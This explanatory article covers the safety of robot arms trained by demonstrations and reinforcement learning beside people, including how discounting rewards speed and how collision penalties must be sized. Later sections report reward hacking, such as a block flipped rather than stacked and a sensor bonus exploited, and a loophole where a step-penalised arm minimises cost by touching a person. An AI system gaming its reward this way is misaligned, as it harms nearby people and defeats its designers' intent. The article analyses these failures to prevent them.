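# Safety of robots that learn from demonstrations and rewards in workspaces shared with people

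## Robots that learn from demonstrations and rewards while working near people

For most of their history, industrial robots have worked behind fences and repeated motions that an engineer programmed in advance. Both practices are becoming less common. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms built to run next to people. They made up 4.8% of the industrial robots installed in 2019 (about 18,000 of 373,000), according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020). The federation's *how robots work alongside humans* puts the share at 10.5% for 2023. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the field relied on hand-written rules into the 2010s, then turned to deep learning, copying human demonstrations, and trial and error, and has recently built large language and vision models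 into these methods.

A robot that learns its motions and works without a fence poses a particular safety problem because nobody has specified its path in advance and a person is within its reach.

Suppose a robot arm picks parts from a mixed pile on a table and drops each one into the right bin. A person across the table takes other parts from the same pile for their own work. Cameras above the table and on the arm's wrist show the pile, the bins and sometimes the person's hands. Engineers chose the arm, the cameras and the training method, but training determines the arm's route from pile to bin.

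### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

The policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next motion. The sorting arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a small gripper movement many times a second. A large policy that also accepts a verbal instruction ("brass fittings to the left") is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Many policies output a probability distribution over motions, from which the robot draws a sample, so the same scene can produce different movements.

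Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task or steering the robot through it. In a well-known failure, a small error carries the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next error tends to be larger, and so on. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that even without this drift, the policy can at best perform as well as its data.

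Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error instead. A reward, a number that scores the robot's behaviour, arrives at each time step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

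Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below one. Suppose the sorting arm receives a reward of 1 when a part lands in the right bin and 0 at all other steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a part that lands at step 100 adds $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, to the return. Most current methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates the return that will follow a motion in a given situation. They then adjust the policy towards motions with high estimated returns.

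### Ways of combining the two

Pure trial and error is a poor way to start training a real robot arm. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, random movements will almost never earn it, and they wear out the hardware. Demonstrations show the robot which movements lead to success, and rewards let it improve on them. Engineers combine demonstrations and rewards in several ways, often using more than one in the same system.

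One approach is for the robot to imitate first and practise afterwards. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They fine-tuned the resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations of a single task, then let the robot attempt the task while people labelled each outcome. Their pre-training already weights actions by estimated value, so it is not strictly imitation. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to a humanoid meant for shops and trains it on a mixture of steered demonstrations, the robot's own successful runs and human rescues of failing runs.

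An RL algorithm can also keep demonstrations in its replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from repeatedly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) put 20 to 30 demonstrations into one buffer and the robot's own attempts into another, and drew half of every training batch from each. Most of their assembly and handling tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot. The trained policies succeeded in every evaluation trial, while imitation learning on a similar amount of human data averaged about 50% success.

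A third method trains the policy on a weighted sum of the ordinary RL loss and an imitation term that grows as the policy's action departs from the demonstrated one. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, in which a small network adjusts the motions that a frozen VLA proposes and a penalty keeps the result near those proposals. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) runs the trial and error in simulation and keeps the policy close to real demonstrations. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) put imitation into the reward instead. In *Human-Robot Gym*, their set of simulated tasks in which an arm works next to a moving person, the arm earns a bonus for acting like a hand-written expert program. It outperformed that expert in the pick-and-place task.

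How well an imitation term works depends on the demonstrations. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) retrained a simulated arm with human demonstrations that went round an obstacle but stopped short of the goal. Two methods with an imitation term ended with success rates of 0% and 17%. An alternative that confined imitation to a separate network, and let it influence the policy only through the critic, reached 83% to 100%. But in another scene, where a tall box was in the way, the plain imitation term did far better than the alternative.

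Finally, a person can correct the robot while it trains. In the system of Luo and colleagues, an operator watches the arm, takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong, and then hands control back. The operator's corrections are stored in both buffers, while the policy's own movements before and after them are stored only in the buffer of robot experience. Operators intervene often at first and less as the policy improves. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies several causes of these interventions, including a critic whose wrong estimates keep driving the arm away from its target and normal exploration that risks hitting surrounding obstacles.

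If the sorting arm swings towards the wrong bin and the operator takes over and finishes the job, the attempt still counts as a success. The final reward then spreads backwards over the whole attempt, including the wrong swing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, lowered the estimated value of the segments that led to an intervention and raised the average success rate on five real tasks from 58.0% to 82.5%. *ReF-HIL* (2026) similarly criticises methods that store a correction as just more data for making no explicit use of the operator's judgement that the robot should be doing something else.

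### Where the reward comes from

A person or a program has to decide whether the part is in the right bin. This is often the job of a success detector, an image classifier that takes a camera image and outputs yes or no. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which took about five minutes to collect, and its accuracy was usually above 95%. Such detectors are brittle. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHIL* that a fixed detector agreed poorly with human confirmations once the lighting changed, and they updated theirs with the operator's confirmations during training.

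The person can also be the only judge of success. Xu and colleagues had a supervisor mark each attempt as a success (1) or failure (0) when it ended. In simulation, neither a classifier nor a judge is necessary, because the program has the position of every object. Sun and colleagues used a camera to keep a simulated copy of the workspace matched to the real one, and computed the reward from the gripper's progress towards the goal and its distance from obstacles.

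This training setup barely accounts for the worker across the table. A success detector for the sorting arm checks parts and bins. Luo and colleagues crop their camera images to the area of interest, which is sensible for learning to insert a memory card, but a similar crop could remove the worker from view. In tasks with grasping, they also add a small penalty to the reward for opening and closing the gripper unnecessarily. A supervisor who marks success or failure could in principle fail an attempt that frightened somebody, but only if instructed to, and a single 0 at the end would not identify which movement was at fault.

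### Kinds of shared work

A shared workspace is a space that a person and a moving robot can both reach during normal work. People share such spaces with robots in different ways, and EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, distinguishes three:

- In coexistence, person and robot share the space but not a task, as when a worker passes a mail-delivery robot in a hallway.
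- In cooperation they share a goal but work on separate tasks, as when a robot lays out parts for someone who assembles them.
- In collaboration they divide the steps of one task between them in time and space, as when they lift a heavy object together. With that kind of joint handling in mind, "physical collaboration" is the clearer name.

The labels vary between sources. An infographic from the International Federation of Robotics uses "coexistence" for separate workspaces without fences, and adds "sequential collaboration" for a shared space in which person and robot take turns. Under EU-OSHA's definitions, the sorting table is coexistence because the person takes parts for a job of their own. It would be cooperation if the person assembled what the arm had sorted, and physical collaboration if the arm held a part steady while the person drove in a screw. The table is still a demanding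 case of coexistence because both reach into the same pile, and EU-OSHA notes that person and robot get in each other's way most often when both go for the same object.

### Hazard, exposure and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, exposure and harm. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as the moving arm, a sharp part in the gripper, or a gap between the gripper and the table edge where a finger could get caught. Exposure is how often and how long a person is within the hazard's reach. Harm is the injury. An arm that swings fast in an empty room is a hazard with no exposure. By contrast, the federation's 2020 paper describes a safe cobot with a sharp tool, which is dangerous to the person next to it however slowly it moves. Retraining a learned policy can change both hazard and exposure without any change to the hardware, because the arm may then swing faster or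 cross the person's side of the table.

The co-worker at the table is the obvious person to protect, because their hands are in the pile for hours a day. The teacher is exposed for less time, but at a riskier stage of training. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, people sometimes reset the task by hand between attempts and put parts back into fixtures during the period when the policy was still trying partly random actions. For tasks with contact, a low-level controller limited what those actions could do. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats safety during exploration and safety during execution as separate problems. A teacher can also stay away from the arm altogether. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the operator demonstrated in virtual reality by guiding a simulated arm, but the work was fiddly, and only 10 of 230 attempts at a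 complete demonstration met the criteria.

Passers-by also cross behind the table on their way to other stations. EU-OSHA recommends training for the people who work with a robot and floor markings for everyone else, so passers-by have at most the markings to guide them. Robots in shops and homes will meet many more people who have had no training.

### What a fixed path made easy

A conventional robot arm follows the same path at the same speed on every cycle. An assessor can watch it run, find each point where it passes close to a person or a fixed surface, and measure the speed or contact force there. The assessor can then slow the arm at that point, move the table or put up a guard. The result stays valid until someone edits the program. After a morning beside the arm, workers also know where it will go next. EU-OSHA asks for robot movements that are visible, predictable and logical,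 because people avoid contact better when they can see it coming.

A learned policy makes a robot's motion much less predictable. The robot's path depends on the camera image, so it can change with the position of the parts, the lighting and perhaps the colour of a person's sleeve. A hundred safe cycles are evidence that the robot is safe with those hundred arrangements of parts, and somewhat weaker evidence that it will be safe with the next. Thumm and colleagues name the potentially unpredictable actions of RL agents as a main obstacle to their use around people. Retraining, the main attraction of these systems, can change the motion again after the safety assessment.

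The robot can also be slow to react to people. The VLA that Xu and colleagues build on produces 50 actions at once, enough for one second of movement. The robot typically carries out the first portion, for example 20 actions, before it plans again from a new observation. Those 20 actions take 0.4 seconds, during which the policy does not respond to a hand entering the scene. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 40 centimetres in that time.

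The arm's length and its motors' top speed are fixed, and software can cap the size of each commanded step whatever the policy outputs. An assessor can therefore consider everywhere the arm could go instead of predicting where it will go. According to the federation's 2020 paper, when a robot adapts to a worker's movements, the whole range of its possible motion has to meet the safety requirements because that motion is not completely predictable. The same reasoning applies to a learned policy, but it is restrictive. Taken literally, it treats every point within the sorting arm's reach, including the person's side of the table, as a place where the arm might arrive at full speed.

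Two established methods make the requirement practical by limiting the robot's motion according to what the person is doing or what a contact could do to them. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can touch it. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps its energy, force and pressure below limits for pain or injury. A safety filter can enforce either method on a learned policy. The filter is a separate program that checks each proposed motion and changes or stops it if it could be unsafe. In the simulated tasks of Thumm and colleagues, the robot picks and places objects next to a person under SSM but hands objects over under PFL, because an arm that always stopped short of the person could never complete the handover.

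## Why rewarding task completion makes a robot move faster

The sorting arm receives a reward of 1 for each part it bins correctly, regardless of its speed. Training on this reward still tends to make the arm faster, because the discount factor reduces the value of later successes.

### How time pressure gets into the reward

Suppose the policy chooses a motion ten times a second and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. A part that lands after 10 seconds, at step 100, is worth $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. A part that lands after 7 seconds is worth $0.99^{70} = 0.495$, or 35% more. In general, at $f$ steps per second, a success after $\tau$ seconds is worth

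$$V(\tau) = \gamma^{f\tau}$$

so saving $s$ seconds multiplies the value by $\gamma^{-fs}$, however long the task took to begin with.

If the arm covers the same path in 7 seconds instead of 10, its average speed rises by 43%. Kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of speed. If speed rises by this proportion at every point on the path, the arm's kinetic energy roughly doubles throughout, since $(10/7)^2 \approx 2.04$.

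The control rate matters as much as the discount factor. At 50 steps a second, with the same discount factor of 0.99 per step, finishing in 7 seconds is worth 4.5 times as much as finishing in 10. Engineers usually choose the discount factor to keep training stable, so changing the control rate can make a robot move faster without anyone intending it.

Discounting is one of several ways a reward can favour speed, and a penalty for each step is another. Amin and colleagues gave their robots a reward of −1 at every step until the task succeeded, and a large extra penalty if it failed. The return of a successful attempt is then minus the number of steps it took, and the critic learns to predict how many steps remain. Training favours motions that bring the task closer to completion than the critic predicted.

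A time limit has a similar effect, but only around the deadline. Luo and colleagues ended each attempt to insert a memory card after 100 steps, or 10 seconds, so a slower success would have counted as a failure. Time limits in tests can also favor faster motion. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a policy on 120 simulated tasks with time limits. Playing its motions back 1.9 times faster, with no retraining, raised its success rate from 46.2% to 53.3%.

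Finally, people may choose between trained policies by throughput, the number of successes per hour. This favors faster policies even if the training reward did not.

The table compares two attempts under each scoring rule, again at ten steps a second. The last column gives the success rate that a policy taking 7 seconds must exceed to beat one that always succeeds in 10 seconds, if failed attempts also take 7 seconds.

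| Scoring rule | Success in 10 s | Success in 7 s | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 0.366 | 0.495 | 74% |
| Cost of 1 per step, 1,000 for a failure | −100 | −70 | 97% |
| Time limit of 8 s | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Successes per hour | 360 | 514 | 70% |

With the discount but no penalty for failure, a policy that hurries and drops a quarter of the parts scores slightly better than a slower one that drops none. A large penalty for failure removes most of the incentive to hurry so carelessly. But it protects the person across the table only if someone has defined hurting them as a failure. Without that definition, a robot that brushes the person's sleeve and still gets the part into the bin loses reward only for the time the contact took.

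Some robustness tests count this persistence as success. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) had people drag objects away, pull on a towel the robot was folding and twist against its hand for up to four seconds. The policies finished the task in 96% of these trials on average. This is a good result for a robot that has to cope with bumps and slips, but it also means that the policies usually kept going when a person pushed against the robot, and had no incentive to treat the push as a signal to stop.

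### The pace that imitation inherits

Imitation learning puts no value on finishing sooner, so the policy takes on roughly the pace of the people who recorded the demonstrations.

Demonstrations are usually slow. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ALOHA, a popular two-armed robot that an operator steers through a second pair of arms. An operator takes more than 15 seconds to cut a piece of tape and stick it to a box, and more than 22 seconds to put a velcro shoe on a foot. People can do either task with their own hands in under 5 seconds. Operators are slower because they see the scene less well than they would in person, the robot lags behind their movements, and they are trying to record successes.

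Amin and colleagues found that corrections during training are useful for fixing large mistakes, but noted that even experts cannot use them to improve something as subtle as overall speed.

A policy only approximately inherits the speed of its demonstrations. Moon and colleagues trained one policy on all 74,546 episodes of a collection of steered demonstrations and another on the fastest 16,609, whose pace was 1.5 times that of the full set. The second policy was only 1.07 times as fast as the first.

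The slowness of imitation comes from the recording equipment, and engineers can edit it out of the data, so counting it as a safety feature would be a mistake. *RePace* (2026) speeds up demonstrations before training and uses no reward. On 40 simulated tasks, it cut the completion time of successful attempts by 36.4%, while the success rate fell from 97.45% to 92.45%. In a set of pick-and-place tasks, successful attempts took 34.7% fewer steps, and the success rate fell from 48.0% to 41.2%.

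### What happens to task time after training on a reward

Real robots have shown this effect for some years. In 2024 Luo and colleagues reported an average cycle time of 5.4 seconds for policies trained by RL, against 9.6 seconds for imitation policies trained on similar data. They attributed the difference to discounting, with factors of 0.97 or 0.98 at ten steps a second, which reward speed more strongly than the example above. On the memory card task, the time fell from 8.3 to 4.8 seconds, which makes a success worth 2.9 times as much at a discount factor of 0.97. The gains varied a lot between tasks. The time to fit the top panel of a shelf fell from 8.9 to 2.4 seconds, while the time to flip an object in a pan barely changed, from 3.9 to 3.8.

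Some more recent comparisons show much smaller reductions in task time. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that its RL-trained policies took an average of 5.46 seconds over five tasks. An imitation policy took 7.73 seconds when trained on 20 demonstrations and 5.83 when trained on 100, so RL saved only 6% compared with the better baseline. In *REFINE-DP* (2026), RL fine-tuning reduced a humanoid's task times by 15% on average.

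Lei and colleagues compared a trained policy with people steering the robot remotely, on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. In the time the policy needed for 20 successes, the expert who had recorded its demonstrations managed 17 and a beginner 13. This is not a clean test of a completion reward, because the reward explicitly penalized standing still. It was −1 at every step in which the block hardly moved, plus penalties for the block's distance from its target and for jerky actions.

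Their other seven tasks are closer to the sorting arm. In these, the robot earned 1 for success, with a small penalty for each step and another for jitter. Successful box-folding attempts took 1,266 steps and 65.1 seconds with an imitation policy, and 832 steps and 41.4 seconds after RL. They attribute gains of this kind to the reward, a more compact camera input that takes less time to process, and generating each action in one computation instead of ten. The last accounts for about 4 of the 24 seconds saved in box folding, since the same method with the slower generator took 45.6 seconds. The step count is better evidence of the reward's effect, because faster computation does not by itself reduce the number of steps.

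A policy can also finish in fewer steps without moving the arm faster, if it hesitates less, takes a shorter route or no longer needs a second attempt at a grasp. Lei and colleagues mention reduced dithering as part of the effect. The doubling of kinetic energy in the worked example assumes that the arm covers the same path without pauses in both cases. If the arm had spent three of its ten seconds hovering over the pile, it could finish in seven without moving any faster.

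Results from Amin and colleagues suggest that training mainly improves speed once nearly every attempt succeeds, because time is then most of what is left to gain. They trained a robot, without human corrections, to fold T-shirts and shorts. The first round of practice brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly raised throughput. Over both rounds, throughput rose by 50%. The algorithm also matters. Another method trained on the same data reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower.

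### Is discounting enough on its own?

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedAug*, call discounting a highly sample-inefficient way to gain speed. Trial and error can only reinforce motions the robot tries. A policy trained on slow demonstrations produces almost only slow motions, and small random variations on them are mostly slow too.

Their remedy is to show the policy a range of speeds before RL begins. They speed up each stretch of the demonstrations by a random factor of up to three and train the policy to imitate the result. This policy is unreliable, but it already produces fast and slow versions of the same movement. RL with an ordinary completion reward and a discount factor of 0.99 then selects and refines the versions that work.

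In simulation, the method doubled the original speed with 37% of the training steps that plain RL needed, averaged over three tasks. On the simplest task, lifting a block, it took 0.7 million steps and plain RL took 3.6 million. Plain RL still doubled the speed on all three tasks, with success rates of 97% to 99%, even though its reward contained nothing about speed. This is probably the cleanest evidence available that a completion reward makes a robot faster. It shows that discounting does push the robot to move faster, but that the robot can need a great deal of practice before it speeds up.

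Nam and colleagues had a real robot arm practice putting small blocks into a box, and after 16 minutes its throughput had risen from 11.4 to 20.8 successes a minute. Plain RL gained little in the same time. An operator kept supplying new blocks and ended an attempt if the robot did something dangerous, such as hitting the table hard. Nam and colleagues warn that early fine-tuning may raise safety concerns because the policy is still picking its speeds at random.

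In a toy experiment, a point moved through a maze and bounced off the walls. Policies that started out at a high fixed speed took the corners too fast and kept bumping into the wall for a long time during training. Hitting the wall delayed them a little, but slowing down would have delayed them too.

Yuan and colleagues reward speed explicitly. They keep an imitation policy unchanged and train a second, small policy that uses camera images to choose how fast to play the next motions. At each step, the second policy receives the usual reward for success plus a bonus of $\alpha v^{\beta}$, where $v$ is the chosen speed multiplier and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The robots ran more than 2.4 times faster on six tasks, three of them simulated. When pouring almonds, the robot moved quickly while opening the lid and picking up the can, slowed down to pour, and sped up again to put the can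 back.

With $\beta = 0$, training became unstable. The authors read this as the result of relying on the discount factor alone, which would support Nam and colleagues. Their formula allows another reading. A task that takes $N$ steps at normal speed takes $N/v$ steps at speed $v$, so the bonuses add up to

$$\frac{N}{v}\,\alpha v^{\beta} = \alpha N v^{\beta-1}$$

before discounting. With $\beta = 2$, the value the authors settled on, the total grows in proportion to speed. With $\beta = 1$ it does not depend on speed, and with $\beta = 0$ it is larger for a slower robot, at least if attempts end on success. The unstable runs may therefore have combined a discount that favoured speed with a bonus that favoured delay.

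In the almond task, the policy learned to slow down for pouring because spilt almonds counted as failure. When the researchers removed the camera images, the robot still ran fast but failed much more often, because it could no longer detect which moments needed care. The robot would likewise slow down for a hand next to the can only if hands had affected success during training.

### Faster on average with a lower peak

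The crudest way to speed up a robot is to play every recorded motion back at a higher rate. Raising the rate by a factor of $k$ multiplies all speeds by $k$ and all accelerations by $k^2$. Hesitations in the recording become short stops, with hard braking before and hard acceleration after.

Moon and colleagues changed the timing of the demonstrations selectively. They trained a model on recordings of operators steering a robot and of people moving a gripper directly by hand, which is faster. For each piece of a path, the model predicts how fast someone moving the gripper by hand would have gone. The researchers then kept the paths of the steered demonstrations, replaced their timing with the predicted timing, and trained a vision-language-action model on the result, again without a reward.

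In simulation, the retimed policy moved its gripper 2.4 times as fast on average as a policy trained on the original timing. Its peak speed was 0.52 metres per second, compared with 0.69 for the original policy sped up uniformly to about the same average speed. The retimed policy also had 52% less jerk (a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes) and succeeded in 60.8% of attempts, compared with 53.0%. On a real robot, a retimed policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 attempts.

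So a large gain in average speed need not bring an equal gain in peak speed. The policy's peak speed still rose from 0.30 to 0.52 metres per second, which triples the kinetic energy at the fastest moment. Speeding up the whole motion by the same factor would have multiplied that energy by more than five.

The model sped up the arm by a factor of 1.57 just before and after the gripper closed or opened, compared with 1.28 in open stretches of the path, because people who hold the gripper themselves hesitate less around a grasp. The arm still moved more slowly near a grasp than elsewhere, but at the sorting table it grasps objects from the pile, where the other person's hands are.

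*PathTime-VLA* (2026) also separates the path from its timing, but learns the timing by RL. It succeeded about as often as the same system at a fixed normal speed (58 of 60 attempts against 57) and finished sooner. At higher fixed speeds, successful attempts were faster still, but more attempts failed. In both studies, adjusting the speed moment by moment worked better than raising it throughout.

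### Which speed matters to a person

Cycle time is the usual measure in this research, but it is a poor predictor of a collision's effects. At least four kinds of speed should be distinguished.

Average speed is the length of the path divided by the time taken, including pauses, and it determines throughput. Two motions with the same average speed can have very different peak speeds. Suppose the gripper travels 0.7 metres in one second. If it accelerates for half the time and brakes for the other half, it peaks at 1.4 metres per second. If it accelerates for a fifth of a second, cruises, and brakes for a fifth of a second, it peaks at 0.875 metres per second. Its peak kinetic energy is then less than half as large, but it has to accelerate and brake harder.

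A robot's speed towards a person is the part of its velocity that closes the gap between them. It equals $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity of a point on the robot and $\mathbf{n}$ is the unit vector from that point to the nearest part of the person's body. A gripper passing in front of someone at 1 metre per second has almost no speed towards them as it goes by, while one heading for their chest at 0.3 metres per second is slower but on course to hit them. The person's own movement can also close the gap, and a learned policy may change the robot's direction at its next step, so sideways motion can quickly become motion towards the person.

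The fourth is the speed of the part of the arm that would hit a person. Researchers tend to measure the gripper's speed, but the elbow or forearm may be the first to hit someone leaning over the table. When an arm turns about its base, a point 0.4 metres from the axis moves half as fast as one at 0.8 metres, but a collision there may involve more of the arm's mass. An arm with seven joints can also swing its elbow while the gripper stays still, so a cap on gripper speed does not limit the speed of the rest of the arm. Contact limits separately address how much energy a given body part can tolerate.

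### A robot that is fast only when nobody is near

These distinctions make it possible to test whether a faster robot is more dangerous by comparing three robots that each move their gripper along a 4-metre path, one metre of which runs close to a person.

- The steady robot moves at 0.4 metres per second throughout and takes 10 seconds.
- The considerate robot moves at 1 metre per second where nobody is near and at 0.2 next to the person. It takes 8 seconds.
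- The hasty robot moves at 1 metre per second everywhere and takes 4 seconds.

The considerate robot is faster than the steady one by any measure of productivity, but it has a quarter of the kinetic energy when it is next to the person. The claim is therefore true for the speed of the nearest part of the robot while someone is within reach, but false for cycle time or average speed.

A completion reward values a second saved beside a person the same as a second saved in an empty room. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, success is worth 0.366 for the steady robot, 0.448 for the considerate robot and 0.669 for the hasty robot. The hasty robot scores highest even though it passes the person with 25 times as much energy as the considerate one. Training that starts from the steady robot might pass through something like the considerate robot's behavior, but nothing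 in the reward would keep it there.

For the arithmetic to hold, the considerate robot also has to detect people reliably, including those who walk in from behind, and slow down before they are within reach. The faster it is moving, the more distance it needs to do this, and a policy that commits to 0.4 seconds of motion at a time may take up to that long to start slowing. The considerate robot also loses its advantage if people are close for too much of the path. With two of the four metres next to the person, it needs 12 seconds and is slower than the steady robot. At the sorting table, where the robot and the person reach into the same pile all day, the stretches with nobody near may be short.

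Higher throughput also changes the person's exposure to the robot. An arm that sorts 514 parts an hour instead of 360 passes the person 43% more often, even if each pass is no more dangerous than before. If the factory uses the time saved to sort more parts, the total number of passes rises. If the number of parts is fixed, the arm makes the same number of passes and finishes earlier, so the person spends less time beside a moving robot.

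Training favors a robot that slows down near people only if moving fast near them lowers its score. The most common way to do this is to penalize collisions.

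## Collision penalties and safety constraints in the learning objective

The sorting arm could knock the other person's wrist on its way to the bin for any of four reasons, and a collision penalty does not fix all of them.

### Four causes of a learned collision

The reward may not account for the person. The sorting arm, for example, receives a reward of 1 for each part it bins. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated arm to pick small objects off an open palm. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons, the paper's threshold for discomfort, in 52% of attempts.

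The reward may also include too small a penalty for hitting a person. In *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to adjust a delivery robot's motion planner in simulated corridors with 17 pedestrians. The robot lost 10 points for every time step and earned 50 for reaching the goal. It lost another 50 points for each step in collision below 0.4 meters per second and 150 at higher speeds, so a slow collision lasting one step raised the total reward if it saved more than five time steps. The penalty for running out of time was 1,500 points, ten times the penalty for a step in a fast collision. The same penalty applied if the planner could no longer find a path, which could also happen after a collision.

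A third cause is reward hacking, which Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) define in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* as a change of policy that raises the return under the training reward but lowers it under the reward the engineer intended. They cite a robot that can learn to flip a block over instead of stacking it, because its reward depends on the height of the block's bottom face. In one of their simulations, they imitated a faulty motion sensor by adding a false bonus that a legged robot could trigger through high contact force and forward speed.

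Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, describe a loophole that could arise at the sorting table. In their example, each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering an unsafe state ends the attempt. If the unsafe state is closer than the goal and its penalty is no larger than that of an ordinary step, the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state. A sorting arm that is penalized for every step, and whose attempt ends when it touches a person, could likewise reduce its total penalty by touching the person. Here the collision itself improves the score, whereas with an underweighted penalty the collision lowers the score, but by less than the robot gains from finishing sooner. The large failure penalty that Amin and colleagues added to their step penalty closes this loophole, provided that a touch counts as a failure.

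Finally, the policy may make an error because the scene is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. A loose sleeve or a person leaning in from behind could cause such an error. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars with a radius of 30 millimeters. Increasing the radius to 35 millimeters cut the share of successful, collision-free attempts from 92.5% to 69.3%.

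The causes can combine. Hao's arm learned to pass within about a centimeter of the thinner pillars because its reward was no higher for keeping a greater distance, and as a result it hit the thicker ones.

### Is a large enough penalty sufficient?

The simplest proposal is to make collisions so expensive that no policy would risk one. The argument that this makes the robot safe needs four premises:

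1. During training, every harmful contact triggers the penalty.
2. The penalty outweighs anything the policy could gain by risking contact.
3. Training finds a policy that scores close to the best possible.
4. The situations the robot meets at work resemble those in training.

If all four hold, the trained policy avoids harmful contact wherever it can.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that if the penalty for failure exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable. Such a policy also performs at least as well as any other safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar threshold.

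The threshold depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much weight the policy gives to future rewards. Because an arm cannot brake instantly, a collision usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. If this delay can last up to $T_f$ steps, the threshold contains a factor of $1/\gamma^{T_f}$. For a delay of one second, that factor is only 1.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, but nearly 200 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps a second.

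The proof assumes that the same motion in the same situation always has the same outcome, but people are less predictable than that. A person can touch the arm at any time, so there may be no situation from which the arm can rule out all future contact. The proof fits a shared workspace better if only contact with a moving arm counts as failure.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance. They ask for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimize the probability of an unsafe outcome, which may still be above zero. If each ordinary step earns between −1 and 0, that penalty is

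$$K = \frac{D}{\kappa}$$

where $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before an attempt ends, and $\kappa$ is the smallest difference in the chance of a safe ending between any two policies. If $D$ is 100 steps and the smallest difference is one percentage point, the penalty has to be 10,000. The less a policy can do about a risk, the larger the penalty needed to make it do so.

Whether every harmful contact triggers the penalty depends on the robot's sensors and on how the penalty defines harmful contact. A simulator computes every contact force, but a real arm may not detect its elbow brushing somebody's shoulder. The penalty may also fail to distinguish a light touch from a dangerous one. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, penalize a simulated arm in proportion to $\tanh(F/20)$, where $F$ is the largest contact force in newtons. This function is almost flat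 above 60 newtons, so a contact of 600 newtons receives almost the same penalty as one of 60. That is reasonable for the bumps against a box that they studied, but it would be a poor way to score bumps against a person.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

In the earlier example, finishing in 7 seconds instead of 10 raised the discounted value of a success by 0.129, to 0.495. Suppose a collision costs $K$, and the faster motion adds $\Delta p$ to the probability of a collision on each attempt. If the arm still delivers the part after a collision, the faster motion pays as long as

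$$\Delta p \cdot K < 0.129$$

With $K = 1$, a collision cancels the reward for one sorted part before discounting. The faster motion then has the higher expected return until it adds about 13 percentage points of collision probability, or one extra collision in every eight attempts. If a collision also ends the attempt and forfeits the part, this threshold falls to about 9 percentage points.

The penalty $K$ has to be about 1,300 for the faster motion to lower the expected return once it adds more than 1 collision in 10,000 attempts. Discounting applies to the penalty too, so if the collision happens halfway through the 7 seconds, the penalty is weighted by 0.70 and $K$ has to be about 1,800.

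Even 1 collision in 10,000 attempts is a high rate for an arm that sorts 514 parts an hour, because it means a collision every 19 hours. Limiting the added risk to one in a million attempts, or roughly one collision in a working year of single shifts, requires a penalty of about 130,000 against a reward of 1.

### What very large penalties do to learning

Penalties of this size make it harder for training to find a good policy. At a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 1,300, the penalty averages 0.13 per attempt, but its standard deviation is about 13. The robot would need around 10,000 attempts to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.13, the size of the gain it has to be weighed against. Luo and colleagues trained most of their policies in 1 to 2.5 hours, which is at most 900 attempts of 10 seconds each. At this collision rate, more than nine in ten such runs would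 contain no collision, so the size of the penalty would not affect them.

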